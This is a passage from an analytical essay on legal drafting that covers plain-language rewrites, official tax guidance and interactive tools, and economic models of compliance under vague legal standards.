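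Nonlawyers gained little from the first revision or from the definitions. Only the middle revision clearly improved their understanding and reading time. Even then, comprehension "remained relatively poor", and they had misconceptions about every version. If unfamiliar terms were the main remaining obstacle, the definitions would probably have helped more. But a short definition may not be enough to correct a mistaken idea of how a mortgage works.

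Penman (1992) was more pessimistic. She asked 18 people to read a complex investment insurance policy in its original form and in three plain versions, and virtually all of them found every version difficult. She blamed the complexity of the underlying concepts. In two further tests, on car insurance and residential leases, readers gave fewer correct answers with a plain English document than with the alternative. The Singapore article points out that Penman designed the alternatives in the car insurance test herself, as prototypes, and that they may also have been plain. If so, that test showed that some plain documents are better than others, which gives little support to legalese.

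Together, the experiments most strongly support changing how sentences are built. In *A Text Type-Specific Approach to Plain Legal Language*, Balogh (2024) suggests that drafters can safely make written legal texts easier by changing syntax and structure, but that changing vocabulary is riskier. For example, moving the definition of "pet" to the end of the lease above did not change its meaning, but replacing "pet" with "animal" would have brought fish back under the rule.

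### The case for blaming the content

Richard Hyland, who defended traditional legal writing in a 1986 article, argued that readers who cannot think in legal concepts won't understand the law, however plain the wording. He thought lawyers write badly because their reasoning is sloppy, and that shortening their sentences doesn't fix the reasoning. The plain statement "killing will be punished" illustrates part of his point, because it is easy to read but would mislead a person who killed in self-defence. An advocate of plain language can correctly reply that this sentence states a different rule from the real law of homicide, not a plain version of it. But this implies that a faithful version has to include the defences and will be harder to read.

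Ződi (2019), in *The limits of plain legal language*, argues that laws are hard to understand mostly for reasons other than their wording. He asks why laws keep getting more complicated after decades of plain-language campaigns in many countries. He cites two studies of large collections of legal text as evidence that vocabulary and grammar do not by themselves explain why people find the law incomprehensible. Sometimes, he says, the linguistically simplest texts cause the most serious problems. The Belgian duty on directors to "properly perform" their tasks is a good example. It would do well on the Flesch test, a readability formula used in some laws that mandate plain English, because the formula considers only the length of words and sentences.

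Ződi attributes the difficulty of laws to the growing number of technical rules and to the way each provision depends on others and on interpretation, and he rejects the common view that the main cause is drafters having to trade clarity against accuracy. A reader of the Belgian cap on directors' liability would have to follow its many cross-references even if every sentence were well written. If Ződi is right, recall tests on short excerpts leave out much of the difficulty, because the reader never has to find the other provisions or work out how they fit together.

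The drafter Francis Bennion, whose 2007 comments appear in *Modern Legal Drafting*, called the plain language movement "always a misconceived and hopeless project" and said it had failed. Martínez and his colleagues also report that the style of American law has changed very little since the 1970s, so by their measure the movement hasn't succeeded. But a style can last 50 years because drafters are used to it, so this history doesn't show that the law needs it.

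### A volcano and a railway gate

Plain wording has caused trouble in at least some cases. After Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, mudflows destroyed several homes in Washington State. The owners' insurer had recently rewritten its policies in plain English. According to *Are Clarity and Precision Compatible Aims in Legal Drafting?*, the old policy excluded damage from any earth movement, "including but not limited to earthquake, volcanic eruption, landslide, mudflow" and other items. The new one dropped the list and excluded earth movement in general. Under the old policy the owners would almost certainly have lost. In *Graham v Public Employees Mutual Insurance Co* (1983), the court held that a jury should decide whether the new policy covered the damage, and the parties settled.

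Insurers can exclude these risks precisely without legalese. "Volcanic eruption" and "mudflow" are ordinary words, and "we do not cover damage from earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, landslides or mudflows" is a plain sentence. The insurer lost precision by cutting content that it presumably thought was redundant. Cautious lawyers worry about such cuts. Nobody can be sure which item on a list is redundant until a case depends on it, and a lawyer who leaves the old text alone is less likely to be blamed.

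Joseph Kimble, an American advocate of plain language, gave examples of simplification that he thought had improved accuracy, but these also cut content. Citibank removed many uncommon events of default from its promissory notes, and Sentry Insurance dropped six of its eight definitions of vehicle types. The shorter documents no longer settle some rare cases, as the Singapore article objects. The companies may have been right to trade some precision for readability, because customers gained more from it than anyone lost on the rare cases.

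Rewriting can also add precision. In 1997 British Columbia dropped "shall" from its revised statutes and defined "must", "may" and "will" instead. Drafters had used "shall" in so many senses that a reference work on judicial definitions had 76 pages of cases about it. Numbered sections, larger print and a table of contents help readers without affecting precision.

The article's own example is section 79 of Singapore's Railways Act of 1905, which imposed a fine of up to fifty dollars for misusing a gate at a railway crossing. The section is one sentence of 123 words with no punctuation, and 78 words separate "person" from "omit", one of its main verbs. The article offers a version of 84 words in three sentences, and claims that precision improved along with clarity. In outline, the rewritten section says:

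- The person who opens a gate must properly shut and fasten it.
- A person who "should reasonably be aware" that a train is approaching must not improperly obstruct the line.

This is easier to read, but the rule has changed. The original forbade crossing while an approaching train was "in sight". As the article notes, that test fits the aim badly, because it lets a farmer drive his cattle onto the track when he can hear a train behind a bend but can't see it. The new test handles the bend better, but it replaces a fairly precise rule with a standard. In the terms Diver used for the pilot rule, congruence probably went up and transparency went down.

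The rewrite also omits a case, and the article does not mention the omission. The original required anyone who went through a gate to shut it behind him. The new version requires this only of the person who opened the gate, so a walker who finds it open can leave it open. A plain sentence can state the old duty in full: "Anyone who goes through a railway gate must shut and fasten it at once." However, a specialist evidently missed this case when rewriting a short section.

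### Can laws be simplified without loss?

Martínez and colleagues say their 2024 results and earlier work indicate that laws "can be simplified without a loss or distortion of communicative content". They add that lawmakers can make laws understandable to the public while "preserving the desired level of conceptual complexity".

This is plausible for a lot of legal writing, at least as a claim about what is possible. Nearly any center-embedded clause can become a separate sentence, as the definition of "pet" did. These clauses are common in legal documents and make reading harder even for lawyers. A legislature could probably help many readers, at little risk, just by splitting up the sentences that contain them.

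The writing experiments only weakly support the broader claim. Participants only produced texts, so nobody tested whether a reader could use the simpler ones, or whether two readers would draw the same conclusions from the two versions. The crimes were also fairly self-contained. None of the tasks resembled the Social Security disability grid, where several factors combine to produce a result, or a company code whose provisions depend on one another. Splitting the clauses of such rules into separate sentences doesn't reduce the number of conditions a reader has to check, and it may create new doubts about how the sentences relate, as with the balcony and the second cat.

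The experiments also did not test whether elaborate wording protects against people who read in bad faith, as drafters often claim. Nobody in the recall tests had anything to gain from a strained interpretation. The insured homeowners did, though there is no reason to think they acted in bad faith. Once the list was missing, they had a serious argument that a mudflow caused by an eruption was not the kind of earth movement that the policy excluded.

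Diver's proposal for measuring precision could be adapted to test the claim properly. Half the participants would get the original text and half the rewrite, and all would decide the same cases, including some unusual ones. If the answers matched and the readers of the rewrite were quicker, the simplification would have lost little that mattered for those cases. Researchers could also pay some participants for every plausible argument they found against liability, to see whether readers of the plain version found more.

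One of the cases for section 79 should be a walker who finds the gate open and leaves it open. Careful readers would conclude that he should be fined under the 1905 text but not under the rewrite. An ordinary recall test would miss this difference, and the rewrite would probably score higher.

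## Plain summaries for the public, detailed rules for officials

Drafters can write a short text for the public and a fuller one for the officials who apply the law, instead of using a single text for all readers. The park could post "No vehicles, wheelchairs welcome" on its gate and give the attendant a manual with the definitions, speed limits and exemptions.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed that a law against stealing and a law telling judges to hang convicted thieves are distinct laws for different people. He thought the command to the judge implied the command to the public, so one text could address both. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, called rules that guide the public "conduct rules" and rules that guide officials "decision rules", and argued that the two need not match. He imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms,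 where lawmakers could send each group its own message.

One of his examples is duress, where someone commits a crime because of a threat. If the law excuses such people, others may give in to threats more readily. If it doesn't, courts will punish people for yielding to pressure that the judges might not have resisted either. Soundproof rooms remove the conflict, because lawmakers can simply tell the public to obey the law and tell judges to excuse anyone who acted under duress.

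In reality the separation is incomplete, and people can work out the judges' instructions from their verdicts. But Dan-Cohen thought some messages reach officials much more reliably than they reach the public. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide to legal ideas, describes how judges might declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse while excusing some ignorant defendants on technical grounds. Dan-Cohen offered this kind of account as an interpretation of existing law, and he neither claimed that anyone had planned the separation nor endorsed it.

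Duress is also an unusually easy case, because the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one. As Dan-Cohen noted, hardly anyone will complain about being spared a punishment he expected. A taxpayer who is denied a deduction he was counting on is likely to complain.

### Writing for trained staff

Diver gave practical reasons for treating the two audiences differently. An agency's staff are more alike than members of the public, and the agency trains them and its supervisors can correct misreadings, so it gains less from wording that everyone understands in the same way. Internal rules also often cover questions such as which violations to pursue first. The best answer to such questions depends on many facts, and a simple rule would send inspectors to the wrong places.

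Rules for officials don't always need to be more detailed than public ones. A loose instruction may be enough for experienced people who share an office. Diver expected more explicit rules where staff are numerous and scattered, as in tax administration, and noted that inspectors who work far from their supervisors need detailed written guidance. He also noted that an internal rule sometimes contradicts the public one, as when an agency plays down a law that is still in force.

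Dividing readers into officials and the public can also be difficult. The Regulatory Review's *The Tax Law System is Only Incomprehensible to Some* (2020) describes federal tax law as a conversation among Congress, the tax agency and taxpayers, in which the government has never defined its audience. A retired teacher and a multinational's tax department both belong to the public, but they need very different texts.

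### Guidance, worked examples and safe harbours

Plain summaries most often come as official guidance, such as the publications and telephone advice of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Explanations like these can help a lot. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) cites an experiment in which accounting students read either a section of the tax code or a commercial explanation of it. Students who read the explanation answered more questions correctly and took less time. But a reader of guidance usually can't tell whether it omits an exception or whether the agency will stand by it.

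A worked example settles one particular set of facts. Suppose the park authority publishes this one: "Ana has a broken leg and hires a scooter that cannot exceed 6 km/h. She may enter." This answers the question for anyone in Ana's position, but a man with a sprained ankle and the same scooter still can't tell whether he may enter, because he doesn't know whether the broken bone mattered. The authority could explain its reasons, but people would have to interpret that explanation too, since it would also be worded generally.

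A safe harbour declares certain conduct lawful in advance without declaring everything else unlawful. For example, the aviation regulator could keep "unreasonable risk" as its rule but add that no pilot under 50 who has passed a full medical examination in the past six months poses such a risk. Those pilots would know that they complied with the rule. A pilot of 57 would still face the vague standard, and might fear that officials would treat anyone outside the safe harbour as suspect. The regulator would also have to tolerate some dangerous pilots who met the conditions. If it tried to exclude them by making the conditions very strict, the safe harbour would mainly reassure people whose cases were already easy.

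The IRS offers letter rulings, which are close to a personal safe harbour. According to Cauble's *Exceptional Cases* (2025), a taxpayer requesting one must pay a fee, describe all the relevant facts and discuss the legal authorities. If the IRS agrees with the taxpayer's view, the taxpayer can generally rely on the ruling, provided the description was complete and the transaction goes ahead as described. A letter ruling gives a precise answer to an unusual case, but people who need plain summaries are the least likely to be able to prepare a request.

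### Simplexity

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) named a common fault in plain guidance. Simplexity occurs when a government presents the law as clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce it. According to the University of Miami's *Smart Takes* (2016), the IRS does this by stating contested law as if it were settled, adding its own gloss, and leaving out exceptions. The results sometimes favour the government and sometimes the taxpayer. Cauble (2019) warned that an agency may even shorten its guidance in this way to avoid seeming too complicated.

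In her 2025 essay, Cauble discusses Blank and Osofsky's example of an aspiring model who gets artificial teeth purely to improve her appearance. The model consults the Interactive Tax Assistant, a question-and-answer tool on the IRS website, and gets the answer that artificial teeth are a deductible medical expense. This is correct for someone who needs them for medical reasons, but not for someone who gets them only for cosmetic reasons.

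Suppose the teeth cost $20,000 and the deduction would cut her tax by $4,000. If she claims it and the IRS never audits her, she keeps the $4,000 and the treasury loses it. If the IRS catches the error, she owes the $4,000 plus interest, and possibly a penalty.

How much the guidance harmed her depends on when she read it. If she already had the teeth, she owed the 4,000 in tax all along, and her real loss is the interest, any penalty and the difficulty of finding money she may have spent. But suppose she read it before deciding whether to buy the teeth, and they were worth only 17,000 to her. She bought them because she expected to pay 16,000 after tax, but they actually cost her 20,000, so she is 3,000 worse off than if she had never bought them, even before interest.

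She has little chance of making the IRS honour the tool's answer. She may escape a penalty if she acted in good faith and with reasonable cause. Her use of the tool would help her case but doesn't guarantee relief. A tax column by Block describes a home seller who deducted a loss because of a mistake in an IRS publication. The Tax Court held that the publication was not an authoritative source of law, so he owed the back taxes and interest. However, the tax lawyer Wood points to the *Wilkes* decision, where the court gave some weight to the instructions for an IRS form.

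One reasonable argument for the strict approach is that if every summary were binding, a taxpayer who knew the answer wasn't meant for her could use it to pay less than the law requires. Cauble finds it untenable to let people pay less tax than they owe because of informal guidance, but she is also dissatisfied with leaving honest readers without a remedy. Her 2015 article on reliance proposed smaller changes, including warnings to callers, relief from penalties and more freedom to amend old returns.

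That last proposal matters because guidance can also lead people to pay tax they don't owe. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a student with a swimming scholarship uses the online tool to find out whether it is taxable. One question is how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform. She chooses "All" because her award letter makes the money conditional on staying eligible for swim meets and says she may have to help with fundraising. The tool then classes the whole scholarship as income, which may be wrong. If it is, she may well never find out, and if she finds out after the deadline for amending her return, her reliance on the tool won't get her more time.

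These losses probably fall most heavily on people without good advice. For many people who prepare their own returns, IRS publications "are the tax law", as Monroe (2017) put it in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Hiring a professional doesn't fully avoid the problem, since many preparers use the same publications, though mostly along with other sources. Audits are also uneven, with one study that Cauble cites estimating that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They are therefore more likely to owe money after following guidance that was too generous.

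Protecting people from penalties doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Potential for Tax Enforcement Through Subregulatory Guidance* (Desmond, 2021) notes that the IRS could promise this protection to anyone who follows its published answers to common questions, while using those answers to take positions against taxpayers. Most people would probably comply, even where they had good arguments that the IRS was wrong.

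### Online tools and chatbots

People used the Interactive Tax Assistant about 1.3 million times in the 2023 filing season. Each answer determines the next question, so users see only the questions that apply to them. This seems like a good way to combine detailed law with simple text, but it depends on users answering correctly. Some of the questions are legal ones in everyday language, and they leave users to interpret the rule's vague terms. For example, a person asking about travel costs must decide whether a trip was "primarily for, and essential to," receiving qualified medical care.

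Cauble's 2026 article reports a survey of 2,191 American adults. She combined four situations with three kinds of guidance (text from an IRS publication, screens from the online tool, and an imagined helpline conversation), which made twelve groups. The share of respondents who interpreted the guidance in a way that was wrong or possibly wrong ranged from 29% to 95% across the groups. These respondents were about as confident as those who were probably right. Between 53% and 75% of them were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of those who were probably right.

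Many also expected protection they might not get. In the two situations where the guidance could lead people to claim too much, 41% and 48% predicted the taxpayer would face no penalty. In the two where it could lead them to claim too little, 56% and 52% thought the taxpayer would get extra time to amend the return.

The error rates don't show how often IRS guidance misleads people in general, because Cauble deliberately chose passages that were open to misreading. Respondents were also judging someone else's taxes, with none of their own money at stake. The survey is better evidence that a readable text can mislead. The passages from IRS publications ranged from about a seventh-grade to a twelfth-grade reading level on one measure, but no reading formula can detect an exception that the writer left out.

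The survey also found that the tool and the publications, though from the same agency, gave people different impressions in all four situations. In one, a man with breathing difficulties follows his doctor's advice to leave a city full of wildfire smoke, but sees no doctor at his destination. Of 176 people who read the publication, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the trip, compared with 53% of the 174 who went through the tool's questions. Every reader of the publication saw a warning that a doctor's advice may not be enough, but the tool shows this only to users who give a particular answer to an earlier question. Case law leaves it unclear whether the man can deduct the trip, so the result doesn't establish which group understood the law better.

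Blank and Osofsky's 2025 book, *Automated Agencies*, proposes that agencies publish the complete decision trees behind their tools. Users could then see the branches they missed, and outsiders could see when an agency changed them. Cauble supports the idea but notes that some users would be misled by details that don't apply to them. Agencies also need better ways to test their tools. Staff often told Blank and Osofsky that the tools worked well because the answers matched the agency's own summaries, but a tool can meet that test while repeating every omission in the summaries.

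A generative AI chatbot, which composes a new answer each time, would raise a different problem. The IRS can check every path through a decision tree before anyone uses it, but it can't predict everything a chatbot will tell people. Cauble's 2025 essay reports that agencies had refrained from using generative AI for legal guidance because of the greater risk that its answers would depart from the law. But a chatbot could let the professional model mention that her teeth were for her career, even if nobody had thought to include a question about it. An agency would have to test whether she would then get the right answer.

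### Do statutes still need to be readable?

Few people read statutes to find out what they may do, so writing them for the public might seem wasteful. The legal scholar Edward Rubin goes further, arguing that most modern statutes are instructions to officials. In his view, legislatures can make them as technical as the policy requires and have officials explain to the public what it needs to know.

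This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks citizens read statutes themselves. But the tax examples show that when people have to depend on the explanations, officials have great practical power to tell them what the law is, even though courts need not accept the officials' version. If courts made the explanations binding, officials could change a statute by misdescribing it, even though they are supposed to be subordinate to the legislature.

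The right to challenge a decision afterwards is only a partial substitute. Britain's benefits department makes around 12 million social security decisions a year, while people in England and Wales filed 2,490 applications for judicial review, on all subjects, in the year to March 2023. Some people have cheaper ways to complain, but a person who never learns that a benefit exists won't apply for it, and so has no decision to challenge.

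The case for knowable statutes requires only that an ordinary person could find the relevant law and reasonably understand its effect without spending an unreasonable amount of time or money. Even if few people tried, a charity or a journalist would be more likely to notice when an official summary was wrong. Good summaries would still save people work, but they wouldn't be the only version people could understand.

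In 1998, Congress tried to simplify the tax law itself. It required the IRS to report every year on what made the law complicated, and a congressional tax committee to analyse the complexity of major new bills. Blank and Osofsky (2022), in *Simplicity Lost*, found that the IRS had stopped delivering its reports after the early years. The committee still produced its analyses, but often too late to influence the bills much.

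## How people behave when they cannot tell where the line is

Someone can read a rule, its official summary and all the worked examples, and still not know whether the rule covers what he plans to do. He has to decide what to do anyway. He may avoid anything close to the line, go ahead and risk breaking the rule, or adopt whichever reading suits him.

Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law, about the facts, and about how the law applies to the facts. A driver may not know the speed limit. He may know the limit but have a broken speedometer. Or he may know that he is driving at 60 km/h in light rain, but not whether a court would call that reasonable. Muchmore argues that the last two kinds are so common in daily life that uncertainty about the law itself matters less than people usually think.

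### Too much care, then none

Uncertainty about a legal standard weakens deterrence, because a violator may escape punishment. But it also rewards extra caution, because each additional precaution improves the chance of meeting the standard. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled both effects together. Economists usually cite the journal article that followed, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

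Suppose each unit of care costs a factory owner 1, the law requires 10 units, and he expects to pay a penalty of 15 if he takes less. If the rule is clear, he takes 10 units, since 10 is less than 15. Now suppose the law asks only for "reasonable care". The enforcer will settle on some number between 10 − *w* and 10 + *w*, with every value equally likely. The owner knows the range but must choose his level of care, *c*, before he learns the number. For any *c* within the range, his expected total cost is

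*c* + 15 × (10 + *w* − *c*) / 2*w*,

where the part after 15 is the chance that the enforcer demands more care than he took.

| *w* | Possible readings | Cost of complete safety | Best choice of care | Owner's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 to 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 to 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 to 16 | 16 | 0 | 15 |

When *w* is 2, each unit of care between 8 and 12 cuts the chance of the penalty by 25 percentage points. Each unit saves the owner 3.75 on average and costs him 1, so he goes to 12. If he stopped at 10, he would face a 50% chance of the penalty and an expected total cost of 17.5.

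When *w* is 6, each unit of care within the range costs 1 and saves 1.25 on average, because it cuts the chance of having to pay 15 by a twelfth. But the first 4 units don't reduce that chance at all, since the enforcer will never accept so little. Complete safety therefore costs 16, and the owner does better to take no care and pay 15. As *w* rises past 5, he goes from taking almost 15 units of care to taking none.

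### What the result depends on

The sudden collapse happens partly because the readings are spread evenly. If most of them clustered near 10, the last few units of care would add very little safety, and the owner would probably stop before the top of the range.

It also matters that the penalty is the same whether he falls short by one unit or by ten. Calfee and Craswell mainly studied courts that make violators pay for the harm they cause. In one of their examples, a railway's sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Suppose the railway is running the socially best level of risk, where the expected harm is 100 and one more unit of risk would add 10 to both the railway's benefit and the harm. It has a 50% chance of escaping liability, so it expects to pay only 5 of the extra harm and gains 5 overall. But the extra unit also makes liability more likely. If the chance of liability rises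 by 8 percentage points, the railway expects to pay 8 more for the original 100 of harm. That exceeds its gain of 5, so it is more careful than it should be. If the chance rises by only 2 points, it expects to pay only 2 more, so it still gains and takes too much risk.

If courts charged the railway only for the harm beyond the permitted level, a slight violation would cost it almost nothing. Extra caution would then bring no benefit, and uncertainty could lead only to too little care. If courts instead charge for all the harm, people may be too careful even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

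The model also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. Calfee and Craswell showed that when violators pay for all the harm, dislike of risk strengthens the tendency to take too much care. In the factory example, the 15 might be a 50% chance of a fine of 30. An owner who dislikes risk might then pay 16 to remove it, even though this costs more on average.

These results undermine a traditional recommendation in the economics of deterrence, which is to double the penalty if violators escape half the time. When care itself reduces the chance of punishment, the right multiplier may be smaller, sometimes less than one. With *w* at 6, raising the factory owner's penalty from 15 to 17 moves him from no care to 16 units, which is 6 too many. Changing the official standard may work better. With *w* at 2, a regulator that wants 10 units will get them by asking for 8. But the regulator has to know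 *w*, and Calfee and Craswell cautioned that very little was known about how changing the official standard affects juries' decisions.

### Why firms ask for clarity

In every uncertain row of the table, the owner is worse off than under the clear rule. At *w* = 2 he pays 12, so he would prefer a clear requirement of 11 units to a vague one centred on 10. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use a similar argument to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A firm already at its best level of compliance gains very little from a small adjustment, but it bears the full effect of a greater chance that the regulator will object.

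A paper summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) found that the effect of uncertainty on firms depends on its source and on how officials enforce the law. According to the summary, legal or factual uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that officials are more likely to act against larger departures from the law.

Clarity may also help the regulator. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which offers an alternative to the deterrence model, concludes that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions and larger private gains. On this account, the market for legal advice gradually reduces compliance, and a regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is unclear.

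Muchmore warns that arguments for certainty are often really arguments about who should gain. A company that asks for a clear rule usually has a particular rule in mind. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) argue in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty* that an unclear line can be desirable when lawmakers don't want the law to influence people's decisions beforehand. For instance, if couples had to share their property after exactly three years of living together, one partner might have a reason to leave in the thirty-fifth month.

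### Lawful conduct that people give up

A factory owner who takes 12 units of care when the law requires 10 wastes 2. When a prohibition is vague, the same caution can make people give up lawful conduct, which is one reason American courts sometimes strike down vague laws.

Suppose a law forbids "political campaigning" by charities, and a charity wants to send a leaflet about housing shortly before an election. The leaflet is lawful, but the charity's lawyer sees a 10% chance that the regulator will disagree and fine the charity 50,000. The expected fine is 5,000. If the leaflet is worth 3,000 to the charity and 20,000 to its readers, the charity will drop it, because it would bear the whole fine but receive only a small part of the benefit.

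This caution is sometimes useful. Uncertainty deters people who have little to gain from conduct near the line, while those with a lot to gain go ahead. A sharp line allows or stops conduct regardless of how much people would gain from it. But screening through uncertainty works well only if the person deciding receives most of the benefit, which isn't the case for the charity.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people need predictable law to be free. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, illustrates this with a conference he attended. He had planned to go sightseeing between the talks he wanted to hear. But sessions ran late and the programme kept changing, so he never left the conference grounds, even though nobody had forbidden him to leave.

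It is much harder to find out how much lawful conduct vague rules deter, because nobody records the leaflets that charities decide not to send. People's own accounts are also unreliable, since a business that doesn't want to invest may find it convenient to blame regulation. Muchmore cites a 2011 US Treasury paper in which Jan Eberly called it a "commonly repeated misconception" that uncertainty over proposed regulations was holding back business investment. But as Muchmore emphasises, proposed regulations differ from existing prohibitions that people can't interpret. Eberly's view is therefore a reason to be sceptical of companies' complaints, but it is little evidence about charities that hold back leaflets because a rule is vague.

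### Self-serving readings and extra effort

Economists usually calculate an expected penalty by multiplying the chances of each step, such as detection, prosecution and conviction. By this method, a fine of 1,000 has an expected cost of 500 under a clear ban that inspectors enforce half the time, and also under a vague ban that they always try to enforce but that courts apply to the conduct half the time. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) challenged the assumption that all uncertainty has the same effect.

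*Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* reports studies in which several hundred students in Israel and the United States answered questions about variations on one hypothetical scenario. The expected sanction was always the same, but the source of uncertainty about it differed. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but imperfectly enforced. A likely explanation is that people can believe they are not breaking a vague rule, whereas they have to admit to themselves that they are breaking a clear one. Because the students had no money at stake, the studies are better evidence that the source of uncertainty matters than of how much it would matter to a business.

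People also look to one another to decide what a vague rule requires. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) reports experiments in which rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but different effects when they did. This suggests that the same vague wording may work well in a workplace where most people are careful and badly in one where they are not.

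Defenders of vague standards often argue that vagueness restrains opportunists, who find an ambiguous law harder to get around than an exact one. In *Behavioral Equity*, Feldman and Smith (2013) questioned this argument's division between good and bad people, pointing out that bad people are not the only ones who try to circumvent the law. If they are right, a standard that hinders a determined cheat may also give many basically honest people room to excuse themselves.

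Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, tested how instructions affect the quality of people's work. They asked participants to edit a document and varied three things, which gave eight combinations:

- whether the instructions were general or detailed;
- whether they mentioned good faith;
- whether anyone would review the work.

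Because participants could do more or less editing than the instructions required, the researchers could measure compliance separately from performance. They expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to work better when combined with an appeal to good faith. They found that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones, at least in work like editing, where people need information and guidance.

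This is some evidence against the idea that vagueness generally makes people try harder. The factory owner takes more care under moderate uncertainty because he knows that more care is always safer. An editor told to "improve" a document may not know whether to correct the commas or rewrite the argument, so doing more isn't necessarily safer for him. Vague instructions probably prompt extra effort mainly when people know which direction is safe and have something to lose.

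### Who finds a rule predictable?

Exact rules may not make people's legal position easier to predict. Raban, a law professor at the University of Oregon, argues that scholars often confuse predictability for lawyers with predictability for the people whom the law governs. A lawyer who already knows the facts can usually predict the result of an exact rule more easily than that of a vague standard. But the people governed by the law act before any dispute arises, usually without reading it, and expect it to match their ordinary understanding of what is fair or normal, so an exact rule may surprise them more than a vague standard would.

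Raban's main example is a California contract case from 1968. A contractor agreed to replace the metal cover of a steam turbine and to pay for any "injury to property" connected with the work. A piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor wanted to show that both sides had meant the clause to cover only third parties' property. Under the traditional rule, a court enforces clear contractual words without hearing such evidence. The California Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the words could reasonably bear that meaning. Critics said the decision destroyed certainty. Raban replied that people expect courts to enforce a contract as they understood it, so the traditional rule would have defeated both sides' expectations if they had agreed on the narrower meaning.

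This is a good argument if courts can reliably find out what the parties meant. But once the turbine is damaged, the contractor has a reason to claim an understanding that never existed, and the owner must predict whom the court will believe. Raban answers that nobody has shown that judges make more mistakes when they consider outside evidence than when they follow the words blindly. That is fair, but he has no figures showing that they make fewer.

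Raban also criticises a 2005 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. A statute barred people from recovering insurance benefits for losses incurred more than a year before they sued. One insurer corresponded with a claimant for two years before refusing his claim, and the court still limited him to losses from the year before his lawsuit. To recover the rest, he would have had to sue before the insurer refused to pay. The rule was clear, but few lay people would have predicted it. The claimant wanted the court to pause the one-year limit until the insurer refused, which is also a fairly exact rule. The case shows that a badly chosen rule can surprise people, but not that a vague standard would have been better.

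A standard is most likely to match people's expectations when they share a norm. Most people have some idea of what counts as deceiving a customer, but pilots and doctors may not agree on what makes the risk of an accident "unreasonable". Sometimes the law aims to change the norm. Raban objects to proposals to define sex without explicit verbal consent as rape, because many people don't put consent into words and could be prosecuted for sex that both partners wanted. Supporters could reply that they want people to behave differently.

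Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Raban quotes Kaplow as one of the scholars who make the mistake, but Kaplow's definition disregards wording, so a vague standard that everyone understands already counts as rule-like. Hayek, whom Raban also criticises, later moved towards Raban's position. Muchmore quotes Hayek as writing in 1973 that decisions may be more predictable if judges are also bound by "generally held views of what is just", even when the letter of the law does not support those views.

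### How to test Raban's claim

Researchers could ask lawyers and lay people to predict the outcomes of the same disputes, then compare their predictions with the decisions of real judges. An exact rule would govern the disputes for half of each group, and a vague standard would govern them for the other half. Raban's argument implies that lawyers would predict more accurately under the rule and lay people under the standard. Some lay participants should make their predictions without seeing the text of the rule or standard, since most people act without reading it.

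Suppose the results came out like this:

| Correct predictions (invented figures) | Exact rule | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 60% | 75% |
| Lawyers | 90% | 70% |

The more predictable version overall would depend on how many people get legal advice before they act. If 20% do, average accuracy is 66% under the rule and 74% under the standard; if 80% do, the figures are 84% and 71%. Raban acknowledges that insurers and other "sophisticated repeat players" take the law into account beforehand, so the best choice for contracts between large companies may be wrong for household insurance.

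Recent survey experiments bear on the part of the claim about lay people. Schwarcz et al. (2026) compared what American consumers believed about homeowners insurance with what they believed after reading key excerpts from the dominant standard policy. Reading the text improved their understanding only moderately in some scenarios and made their answers less accurate in others. The researchers think many people read only part of the text or misread it, especially where a section grants broad coverage and then limits it with exclusions. This supports Raban's view that detailed text can be a poor guide for ordinary people. But the study didn't test a vaguely worded policy, such as one promising "reasonable cover for accidental damage", so it doesn't show that a vague standard would have done better.

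Trained readers also have trouble telling where the line is. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* reports an experiment with 215 law students and four cases. It tested a model which implies that lawyers will often give widely different estimates of how a court will decide, and that each lawyer's estimate will depend heavily on how he would decide the case himself. The results largely confirmed the model. Practising lawyers might do better than students, so a proper test should include both.

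The researchers would also need to decide what counts as predictability. Davis, in *Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, imagines asking ten people for a plaintiff's chance of winning. The outcome seems uncertain if all ten say 50%, and much more certain if all ten say 90%. But ten people who say 90% may all be wrong, as Michigan policyholders might have been about their right to two years of benefits. A test of Raban's claim therefore has to score predictions against outcomes and penalise confident mistakes more heavily than cautious ones. One common method squares the gap between the prediction and the result. If the plaintiff loses, a 90% prediction has an error of 0.81 and a 50% prediction has an error of 0.25.

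Finally, the test should not draw its disputes only from reported cases. As Muchmore notes, disputes that go to court may be very different from the rest. Many people predict the law correctly, act on that prediction and never end up in court, and a test based on reported judgments would leave them out.

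## How vague rules are enforced by officials and courts

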